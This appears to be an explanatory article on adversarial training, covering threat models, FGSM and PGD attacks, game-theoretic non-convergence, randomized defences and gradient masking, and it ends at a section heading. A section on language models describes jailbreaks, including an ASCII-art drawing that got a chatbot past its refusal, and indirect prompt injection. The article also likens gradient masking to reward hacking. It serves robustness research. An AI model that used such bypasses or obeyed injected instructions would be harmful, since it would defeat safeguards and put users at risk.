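# How attacker and defender adapt to each other in adversarial training

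## The two players in adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers make a machine-learning model robust by attacking it during training and teaching it the right response to each attack. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers in 2013 and 2014, and developers of language models now use versions of it too. The attacker is the procedure or model that produces the attacks, and the defender is the model being trained to withstand them. In most versions, the attacker targets the current defender, so changing the defender also changes later attacks. Many of the method's successes and failures come from this dependence.

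### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within stated limits, so that a model gives a wrong output. Researchers had found such inputs for linear spam filters by 2004, according to a survey by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, and in 2013 two groups found ways to construct them for neural networks. The changes can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by shifting each pixel's value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

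An attacker without limits always wins, since it can swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. So a claim of robustness needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to get any wrong label or a specific one. Someone who writes malware, for example, only cares about getting it labelled harmless. The capability is usually a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the attacker may normally change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and ε = 8 is a common choice. If researchers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, the same budget is 8/255, or about 0.03.

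Real attackers have no reason to follow such a rule. Carlini and colleagues still defend it, because it is precise enough to measure and because a model that fails even against attackers who follow it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

An attacker with white-box access knows the whole defender, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs, often up to a fixed number of queries. Gray-box access lies between the two. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameter values. A black-box attacker can also build attacks on another model and try them on the target, and these attacks often transfer. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to test defences with white-box access,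 following the old security principle that a system should stay safe even when its design is public.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

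min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ (theta) stands for the defender's parameters, x for an input such as an image, and y for its correct label. E is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from the data distribution. The perturbation is δ (delta), and S is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. Under the image rule above, S contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. L is the loss on the perturbed input.

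In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the δ that maximizes the loss for each input. In the outer part, the trainer picks the θ that minimizes the average of these worst-case losses. The attacker moves second and knows θ when choosing δ.

For most neural networks nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in reasonable time, so attackers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, does so in a single step:

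x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL tells the attacker how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and looks at the gradient again before each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

The letter t counts the steps, α (alpha) is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. On small photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8. Without the projection, seven such steps could move a pixel 14 away from its original value, which exceeds the limit of 8.

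A linear model with two features can illustrate an FGSM step. The model computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.6), whose correct label is +1, scores 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the model gets it right. The usual loss for such a model, log(1 + exp(−y · score)), rises for this input when x₁ falls and when x₂ rises, so the signs of its gradient are (−1, +1). An attacker using FGSM with ε = 0.2 therefore moves the input to (0.3, 0.8), where the score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The model now answers −1, and the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.80.

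The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × (2 + 1). No other perturbation within the budget lowers the score more, because FGSM is exact on a linear model, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. Their argument also explains why images are so easy to attack. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score can move by εmn, so thousands of invisible pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score. A linear model they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

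### One training iteration

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial training as a game with two alternating steps. The attacker takes a small batch of training examples and runs PGD on the current defender, keeping θ fixed. Then the trainer updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed batch, keeping the perturbations fixed.

In the two-feature model, the trainer would now train on the point (0.3, 0.8) with its correct label, +1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 (the learning rate scales the size of the update) moves the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.16, −0.56). The score on the attacked point rises from −0.2 to 0.2, so the model now classifies it correctly. The next time the same example comes up, the attacker computes a new attack against the updated weights. Here it would choose the same point, because the weights have kept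 their signs. With a learning rate of 3, the second weight would have become positive, at 0.32, and the attacker would then lower x₂ instead of raising it.

The update treats the perturbation as fixed, although it depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this provided that the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for the networks of Mądry and colleagues, who admit this and rely on the observation that the adversarial loss falls anyway. The update also ignores how the attacker will react to the new parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed this in 2014, and explained that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined, so the gradient carries no information about the reaction. They tried smoother attacks that let the update account for it, but got weaker results.

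### Three ways to supply the attacks

The iteration above reruns the attack each time. Developers can also supply attacks in other ways, and what changes during training depends on the method they choose.

With a **fixed attack set**, developers collect the attacks before training and the defender trains on the same ones throughout, so only the defender changes. The attacks may come from people, from earlier models or from gradient attacks on other networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes an advantage of this approach, which is that the model being trained can't influence the strength of attacks computed on a separate, static network. But once the defender has mastered the set, it has little more to learn from it, and if training creates a new weakness, no attack in the set will expose it.

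A **recomputed attack** is generated by running a fixed rule, such as FGSM or PGD, afresh on the current defender, so the attacks can change as the defender's weaknesses change. But the defender's parameters then affect the attack as well as the defense. The loss can fall either because the model resists strong perturbations or because the rule no longer finds them. Tramèr and colleagues found the second problem in single-step training. It is an instance of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attacker although successful attacks still exist.

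A **learned attacker** is a model with its own parameters, which developers train before or alongside the defender's. Its strategy can change as well as its individual attacks, so it may find strategies that nobody programmed. It may also fail to learn, or learn too well. When Tramèr and colleagues discussed an early proposal to train a network that generates perturbations, they expected it to need careful tuning to keep one player from overpowering the other. If the attacker's training stops before the defender's begins, its strategy stays fixed, and it resembles a very large fixed set of attacks unless it can adjust its attempts to the defender's replies.

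### What a low training loss proves

If the loss is small for every δ in S, no allowed attack can succeed. But training only measures the loss at the δ the attacker found, and that loss can be far below the maximum over S. A low training loss therefore shows robustness only to the attacks used in training, on the training examples. Concluding more requires separate evidence that the attacker comes close to the maximum, which Mądry and colleagues set out to gather for PGD.

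Test results have the same limitation. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under a named attack and budget, and the name of the attack matters a good deal. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then attacked it in several ways with ε = 8:

| Attack on the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
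| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. Its true robust accuracy on these images is at most 45.8%, and a better attack could lower this upper bound.

Mądry and colleagues give an example of how misleading a weak test can be. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. But an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image the same shade of grey, so that any classifier can only guess. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues put little value on tests with off-the-shelf attacks and ask for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs against the particular defence.

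### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that such small changes work because classifiers learn patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after the attacker has picked the worst allowed δ for each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

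Suppose a bold feature takes the values 1 and −1 and agrees with the label nine times in ten, while a faint one takes the values 0.1 and −0.1 and always agrees. A classifier that relies on the faint feature alone makes no mistakes, so ordinary training favors it. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can reverse the sign of the faint one in every input, while changing the bold one only slightly.

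To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images until a standard classifier assigned each to a different class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new classifier on the result. The new labels all looked wrong to people, but the new classifier did well on ordinary test images with correct labels, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. On this account, adversarial training works by penalizing reliance on non-robust features. The account probably doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues left room for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights and don't arise directly from features of the data.

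### When the defender is a language model

Most of the above assumes inputs that can be changed slightly and labels that are plainly right or wrong. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words and can't be shifted by a small numerical amount. Gradients can suggest replacements, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reported that the automated attacks of the time fell well short of complete success even on undefended models, and that people attacking by hand did better.

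There is no natural ε either. Rando, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the defender has to protect (*Position*, 2025). An image's correct label depends on the image, so the attacker's change must be small enough to keep that label correct. But instructions for making explosives are unacceptable whatever the prompt, so the attacker may write anything. Counting changed characters would not help much, because prompts with very different characters can mean the same thing. In an attack NIST describes, a chatbot refused a prompt containing a forbidden word, but gave the harmful information when the word was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters.

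Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack on language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards so that it produces content it should withhold, for instance through role-play, persuasion or a string of odd characters at the end of the request. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into the text that a model processes, so that it takes unauthorised actions or reveals private data. NIST calls the injection indirect when the text comes from an outside source such as a web page. The user is then typically the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. Indirect injections are possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

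The right response to a jailbreak is normally to refuse, but a model that refuses every request is useless, even though it withstands every jailbreak. Developers therefore have to check for over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones.

Instead of robust accuracy, researchers mostly report an attack success rate: the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the defender fails. Another language model usually judges what counts as a failure. Judges make mistakes, and according to Rando and colleagues, many count any answer short of a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the content is harmless. Studies also count successes differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn against comparing rates that measure different things, such as the success of a single attempt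 and the success of the best of many. If each attempt at a forbidden request has an independent 1% chance of working, one study could report a success rate of 1% per attempt, while another could report 63% for the same model because it gives the attacker 100 attempts.

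## A linear classifier whose training never settles

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proved that adversarial training can fail to settle even when the defender is only a linear classifier. This can happen when the two players in the min-max game take turns, each adapting fully to the other's last move. Some of the classifier's weights keep changing sign, although a robust classifier exists and a slightly different training method finds it.

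### The rules of the game

The defender predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from the sign of a score w · x, the weighted sum of the features. Feature i has mean μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1. Within each class, the features are independent but may otherwise follow any distribution. The attacker may shift each feature of each example by at most ε.

The defender minimizes a soft-margin loss, the kind that support vector machines use:

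E[ max(0, 1 − y(w · x)) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first part is zero when the classifier gets an example right with a score of magnitude at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction. In the second part, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily the loss penalizes large weights.

A feature counts as non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then move its class means to or past zero. This matches the definition by Ilyas and colleagues, applied to single input features. It is a little crude because it uses only the means. Balcan and colleagues point out that two classes can have the same mean on a feature but distributions so different that no allowed shift makes them look alike.

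In each round, the attacker picks the worst perturbation for the current weights. The defender then chooses the weights that minimize the loss on the perturbed data. Game theorists call such a move a best response.

### Why the weight changes sign

The worst perturbation of feature i is −yε · sign(wᵢ). It doesn't depend on x, so it moves every example in a class by the same amount. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.2 in class +1 and a positive weight, and the budget ε is 0.5. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.5 in class +1, which takes its mean there to −0.3, and raises it by 0.5 in class −1. This reverses the feature's relationship to the label, so the defender gives it a negative weight. The attacker then perturbs the original data in the other direction, which takes the mean in class +1 to 0.7. The defender goes back to a positive weight, the attacker moves the mean back to −0.3, and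 the cycle repeats.

The refitted weight can't have the opposite sign from the feature's attacked mean in class +1. Suppose that mean is negative but the weight is positive. On average, the feature then pushes the score away from the correct label. Because the loss is convex and the feature is independent of the others, setting its weight to zero can't raise the expected loss, and it lowers the penalty. The optimal weight must therefore be negative or zero.

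In a simplified version, this is the only feature, it always equals 0.2 in class +1 and −0.2 in class −1, and λ = 1. Refitting then sets the weight equal to the attacked mean, so the weight alternates between −0.3 and 0.7. At 0.7, the defender's loss is 0.755 on the attacks it has just trained on, but rises to 1.455 once the attacker responds. A weight of zero would give a loss of 1 against any attack.

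Since a refit can also set a weight to zero, sign changes alone don't prove that training never settles. Balcan and colleagues prove it for data with one robust feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features whose means are positive but below ε/2. A sufficient condition is

p < 1 − ½(σ/m + λ/(2m²)) − ½σ√(2/λ)

where m is the square root of the sum of the squared weak means, and σ, taken to be at least 1, is an upper limit on the features' standard deviations. The condition holds if λ is large enough and there are enough weak features to make m large. The defender then keeps at least a fixed share of its squared weight on the weak features in every round. Each of those weights must change sign or drop to zero in the next round, and the weights as a whole can't shrink to nothing. They therefore never converge.

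### The equilibrium that training misses

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Balcan and colleagues show that their game has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomizes. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full ε towards the other class, but shifts each non-robust feature only by its own mean, which is 0.2 in the example, instead of 0.5. Both classes then have mean zero on that feature. Any weight on it would add to the penalty without reducing the expected loss, so the defender's best weight is zero. With zero weight, no shift of the feature affects the loss, so the attacker can't improve on 0.2. They also prove that all equilibria of the game share the same classifier, which puts zero weight on every non-robust feature.

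Alternating best responses don't stay there, because nothing leads the attacker to choose a shift of 0.2. When the weight is zero, the attack rule above gives a shift of zero. The feature then keeps its clean mean of 0.2, the next refit gives it a positive weight, and the cycle starts again.

The defender can avoid the cycle by taking the attacker's reaction into account. Substituting the worst perturbation into the loss removes the attacker from the problem:

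min over w of E[ max(0, 1 − y(w · x) + ε Σ|wᵢ|) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Each unit of weight on feature i now raises the score by |μᵢ| on average, if it has the right sign, while the attack lowers it by ε. For a non-robust feature the gain never exceeds the loss in score, so its weight is zero at the minimum. In the one-feature example, the worst-case loss is 1.455 at a weight of 0.7, 1.255 at −0.3 and 1 at zero. The alternating defender misses this minimum because it treats the last shift as fixed, and a negative weight lowers the loss only if the attacker keeps that shift.

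### One gradient step or many

Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with minimizing the worst-case loss on artificial data, with one feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01. The attacker's budget was 0.02. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% robust accuracy. Minimizing the worst-case loss gave 70% on both, which is what the one robust feature allows. These robust accuracies don't depend on the choice of attack, because one can calculate each point's distance from a linear classifier's decision boundary. The settings don't meet the sufficient condition above, so the problem seems to extend beyond the cases the proof covers.

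Another experiment trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the worst-case loss. With only one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well. Alternating training's robust accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower with two steps per round than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three.

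This follows from Danskin's theorem, although Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. If the attack is exact, a single step on fresh attacks is the same step the other method takes. Further steps on the same attacks use an outdated loss.

In the one-feature example, a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 is a full refit, and the weight alternates between −0.3 and 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that starts near zero still changes sign occasionally, but it stays between −0.03 and 0.07, so its swings are a tenth as large. They would shrink to zero if the learning rate fell towards zero.

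Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, had already found a large difference between refitting and small steps for linear classifiers, using data that some classifier can separate even under attack. In their refitting scheme, the defender may choose any classifier that gets all the training data and all earlier attacks right. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach a given margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example) grows exponentially with the number of features, so remembering every past attack may not help much. If the defender instead takes gradient steps on new attacks, the number of rounds grows only polynomially as the problem gets harder.

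Deep networks are usually trained with one update per fresh attack, which is much closer to the version that works. This is only partly reassuring, because PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. A deep network's loss also isn't convex in its parameters, so following its gradient may not lead to the most robust network. Balcan and colleagues note that their analysis assumes optimal play in every round. Their warning applies more directly when a defender trains for a long time on attacks against an earlier version of itself.

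Neural networks can also fail to settle, even when each trains fully before the other responds. In *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), a learned eavesdropper on a quantum communication link and a learned detector took turns training against a frozen opponent, and the detection rate kept swinging. Such swings can also come from noise in training, so the paper proposes retraining one player several times against an unchanged opponent. If the results vary just as much, noise alone may explain the swings.

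### When attacks have a cost

The equilibrium above relies on an attacker who shifts features that have no effect on the classifier. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) discouraged such needless changes by giving the attacker a small penalty, either for each example it changes or for the distance it moves them. The attacker then moves only the points close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. Once those points have moved, most of what remains near the boundary on their old side belongs to the other class, so the defender does better by changing its prediction there. That makes a different attack optimal. They proved that with either penalty, no pure equilibrium exists, so no deterministic classifier is the best reply to its own best attack.

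A defender can get around this by choosing at random between classifiers. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) gives a small example. Half of the examples have label −1 and lie at 0 on a line. The other half have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1, equally often. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only above ½, and the other only below −½. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can make every answer wrong. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still move the +1 examples to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But whichever way it moves the −1 examples, it fools only one of the two classifiers, so the error rate falls from 100% to 75%.

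If the attacker always moved the −1 examples to the right, the defender could switch to the second classifier for good and cut the error rate to 50%. The attacker therefore has to toss a coin too. When both do, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a mixed equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues proved that under mild conditions, and without a penalty on attacks, the game always has at least an approximate mixed equilibrium. They also found that the defender gains nothing by randomizing when the loss and the set of possible classifiers are convex, though this isn't guaranteed for deep networks. The result fits the pure equilibrium in Balcan and colleagues' work, where the loss is convex in the weights.

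The practical gains from randomizing have been smaller than the theory might suggest. Pinot and colleagues proved that, when attacks carry a penalty, mixing any deterministic classifier with the best response to its optimal attack lowers the worst-case risk. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of two networks reached 55% accuracy under an adapted PGD attack, against 42% for ordinary adversarial training. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack was a poor test because it follows the gradient of the average loss, so in effect it targets a blend of the two networks that the defender never uses. The resulting perturbation may fool neither network even when a different perturbation would fool one of them.

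Their own attack works on the networks in turn and keeps a change only if the mixture's accuracy doesn't rise. In one comparison, it reduced the mixture's robust accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% that one of its members, a single adversarially trained network, achieved under PGD. This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes exact best responses. Meunier and colleagues' mixtures gained only a little over one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and took at least four times as long to train, and they were tested before the new attack existed.

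### When the players need different objectives

All of these games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that the zero-sum form is a mistake once a surrogate loss replaces the number of errors. Gradient methods need a surrogate because an error count changes in jumps. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the defender limits errors by lowering it, but the attacker can raise it without causing any errors.

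Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Only the second causes an error, but its cross-entropy is 0.71, compared with 2.21 for the first, so an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks the first and fails. This can't happen with two classes, because the loss rises exactly when probability shifts from the correct class to the wrong one. The linear game of Balcan and colleagues has two classes, so it doesn't have this problem.

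Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy for the defender but give the attacker a different goal. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most raises that class's score relative to the correct one, then uses the most successful of these perturbations. When used to test nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, this attack gave robustness estimates within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs much more computation.

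The case for training with it is weaker. With ten attack steps, the best checkpoint reached 44.3% robust accuracy against a strong PGD variant, compared with 44.4% for ordinary PGD training. By the end of training, the new method led by 44.1% to 42.6% because it suffered less from robust overfitting, a gradual fall in robust accuracy on test data. Deep networks do have the mismatch between loss and errors, but correcting it didn't make the best checkpoint more robust in this comparison.

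## Single-step training on ImageNet and gradient masking

FGSM always found the worst possible perturbation in the linear game, but in a deep network it only estimates that perturbation from the gradient at one point, and training can make the estimate better or worse. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The trained network seemed to resist single-step attacks almost completely. The following year, Tramèr and colleagues showed that much of this apparent robustness arose because training had weakened the attacks.

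### A network that resisted single-step attacks

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image classifier. For each update, they took 32 images, attacked 16 of them using the network's current weights, and trained on the attacked and clean images together. They drew ε at random for each attacked image, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, because networks trained with one fixed ε resisted only that ε.

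Their attack, Step-LL, is a variant of FGSM. The attacker looks up the class that the network considers least likely for the image, y_LL, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes this class more likely:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

Adversarial training raised accuracy against this attack with ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. But when the attacker took 20 small steps towards the least likely class instead of one large step, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of the images correctly, hardly more than the 0.7% for an ordinarily trained network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, without success, and suggested that such training might need much larger models to work.

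Kurakin and colleagues still expected their network to be fairly safe from black-box attackers, who rely on transfer. Of the FGSM images that fooled one undefended network, 47–59% also fooled another. For the 20-step attack, the share was only 9–15%. So the multi-step attacks that beat the trained network seemed unlikely to transfer, and the network appeared to resist the single-step attacks that did. But they had measured this resistance with single-step attacks computed on the trained network itself, and assumed that it would carry over to attacks computed on other models.

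### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with FGSM instead of Step-LL, the network classified attacked images better than clean ones. It got 76.6% of clean images right, 88.7% of images attacked with ε = 8, and 87.0% of those attacked with ε = 16.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM computes the gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation contains information about that label. Because a single step changes the image simply and predictably, the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with Step-LL, which doesn't use the correct label, and with multi-step attacks, whose perturbations are presumably more varied. They therefore advised against testing robustness with single-step attacks that use the correct label.

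This can't be the whole explanation. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using only Step-LL attacks, so it couldn't have learned how FGSM encodes labels. It still classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 92.3% of clean ones. In a smaller network trained the same way, the gradient could partly reverse after a tiny move away from the clean image. Moving further in the original direction then lowers the loss, so the attack can make an image easier to classify. On this account, misleading gradients partly cause label leaking.

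### Two ways to reach a low loss

Tramèr and colleagues explained these results by looking at what single-step training actually minimizes. It replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the loss at the point that FGSM finds:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

Both the loss and the attacked image x_FGSM depend on θ. If the model is flexible enough, this objective has at least two very different kinds of global minimum. In the first, the network is robust, and no allowed perturbation produces a high loss:

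L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

In the second, the loss is low where FGSM lands but high elsewhere within the budget:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Tramèr and colleagues call this the degenerate minimum. The defender has made the attack worse without becoming robust.

For example, suppose a pixel's value is 100 and ε = 8. The defender's loss is 3 at 92 and falls steadily to 0.1 at 108, so FGSM follows the slope at 100 and moves the pixel to 92. Training could reduce the loss at 92, but it could reach the same low training loss by adding a small ripple to the loss curve, so that the curve rises slightly between 99 and 101 and stays almost the same everywhere else. FGSM then moves the pixel to 108, where the loss is 0.1. The loss at 92 is still 3, but FGSM no longer moves the pixel there during training.

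Because the update rule treats each attack as fixed, it doesn't push the weights toward such a ripple. But once a change in the weights happens to produce one, the attack on that image causes almost no loss, so later updates probably do little to remove it.

The ripple is an example of gradient masking because the slope at 100 is correct for a tiny change but misleading for a change of 8. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) explains the general problem with a thought experiment in which a classifier stops reporting probabilities and reports only the most likely class. A tiny change to the image then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the classifier still gets exactly the same images wrong as before, and an attacker can find many of them by training a separate model that has useful gradients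 and transferring attacks from it.

Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers didn't intend. Here, the formal objective is a low loss on the attacks, while the designers want robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) repeats the comparison and concludes that a defence may rely on gradient masking even when its designers try their best to avoid it.

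### Measuring the masking

Tramèr and colleagues tested their explanation by comparing an ordinary Inception v3 network with the one that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. All error rates below are for ε = 16.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step loss as a share of multi-step loss | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
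| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under Step-LL computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under Step-LL transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Error under Step-LL after a random step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The first row is the attack's approximation ratio. The true maximum loss is unknown, so Tramèr and colleagues used the loss from a multi-step attack instead. Single-step attacks reached only 19% of that loss on the ordinary network and 7% after adversarial training. The multi-step attack may also miss the maximum, so the true ratios could be lower.

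The cosine between two perturbations is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Its fall from 0.13 to 0.02 means that the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which were already only weakly aligned, had lost nearly all of that alignment.

The loss near the images was steep and sharply curved, so its slope was a poor guide to the loss further away. Goodfellow and Papernot had suggested earlier in 2017 that adversarial training does more to flatten the model than to correct its mistakes. But a flatter loss around each image would have reduced the average gradient, which instead had grown from 0.10 to 0.17.

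The transferred attack gives more direct evidence. The trained network misclassified 22.0% of clean images. Step-LL attacks computed with full access to its weights raised this only to 26.6%, while attacks computed on Inception v4, an ordinary network, raised it to 36.3%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, since it could also use the transferred attack. The trained network's own gradients were therefore less useful for attacking it than a different network's. This also undermined the hope that the network would be safe from black-box attackers.

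### The random step

If the curvature is confined to the immediate surroundings of each image, the attacker can escape it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ L(θ, x′, y))

N(0, I) stands for independent random numbers, one per pixel, equally likely to be positive or negative. With α = ε/2, the attacker moves each pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, then takes an FGSM step of size ε/2 from the new point. In the one-pixel example, the random move takes the value to 96 or 104, both outside the ripple. From 96, the gradient step leads to 92, where the loss is 3.

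The Step-LL version of this attack raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8% using only one gradient. An attack with two gradient steps caused 58.3% error. On the ordinary network, the two-step attack was stronger, causing 86.3% error against 80.0% for the one-gradient attack with a random step. Near the images, the trained network's gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

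Adding the random step to training didn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on R+FGSM attacks using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network correctly classified more than 90% of images altered by R+FGSM, but only 18.0% of those altered by a 20-step PGD attack.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, showed that gradient masking develops during training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and ε = 8. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD attacks produced similar losses, but by 60,000 the PGD loss was far higher. The finished network correctly classified 94.0% of clean images and 98.5% of FGSM images, but only 0.01% of PGD images. Later work found that the gap between the two losses can open suddenly.

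They also tested whether discouraging the masking would make single-step training work. In each batch, they attacked one image with both FGSM and a multi-step attack, and penalized differences between the network's scores for the two versions. Accuracy under PGD rose to 46.8%, close to the 47.9% of a network trained entirely on PGD attacks. The extra multi-step image alone can't explain this improvement. On MNIST, training with such an image but without the penalty gave 1.0% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 88.8% with the penalty. These results strongly support the view that masking causes single-step training to fail.

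The results suggest two simple checks, which *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists among the signs that gradients aren't masked: multi-step attacks should beat single-step ones, and attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't. Masking can also come from randomness in the model or from operations without useful derivatives, and it still misleads researchers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe masking in a recently proposed defence that combines predictions from several noisy versions of an image. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

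### Attacks from static networks

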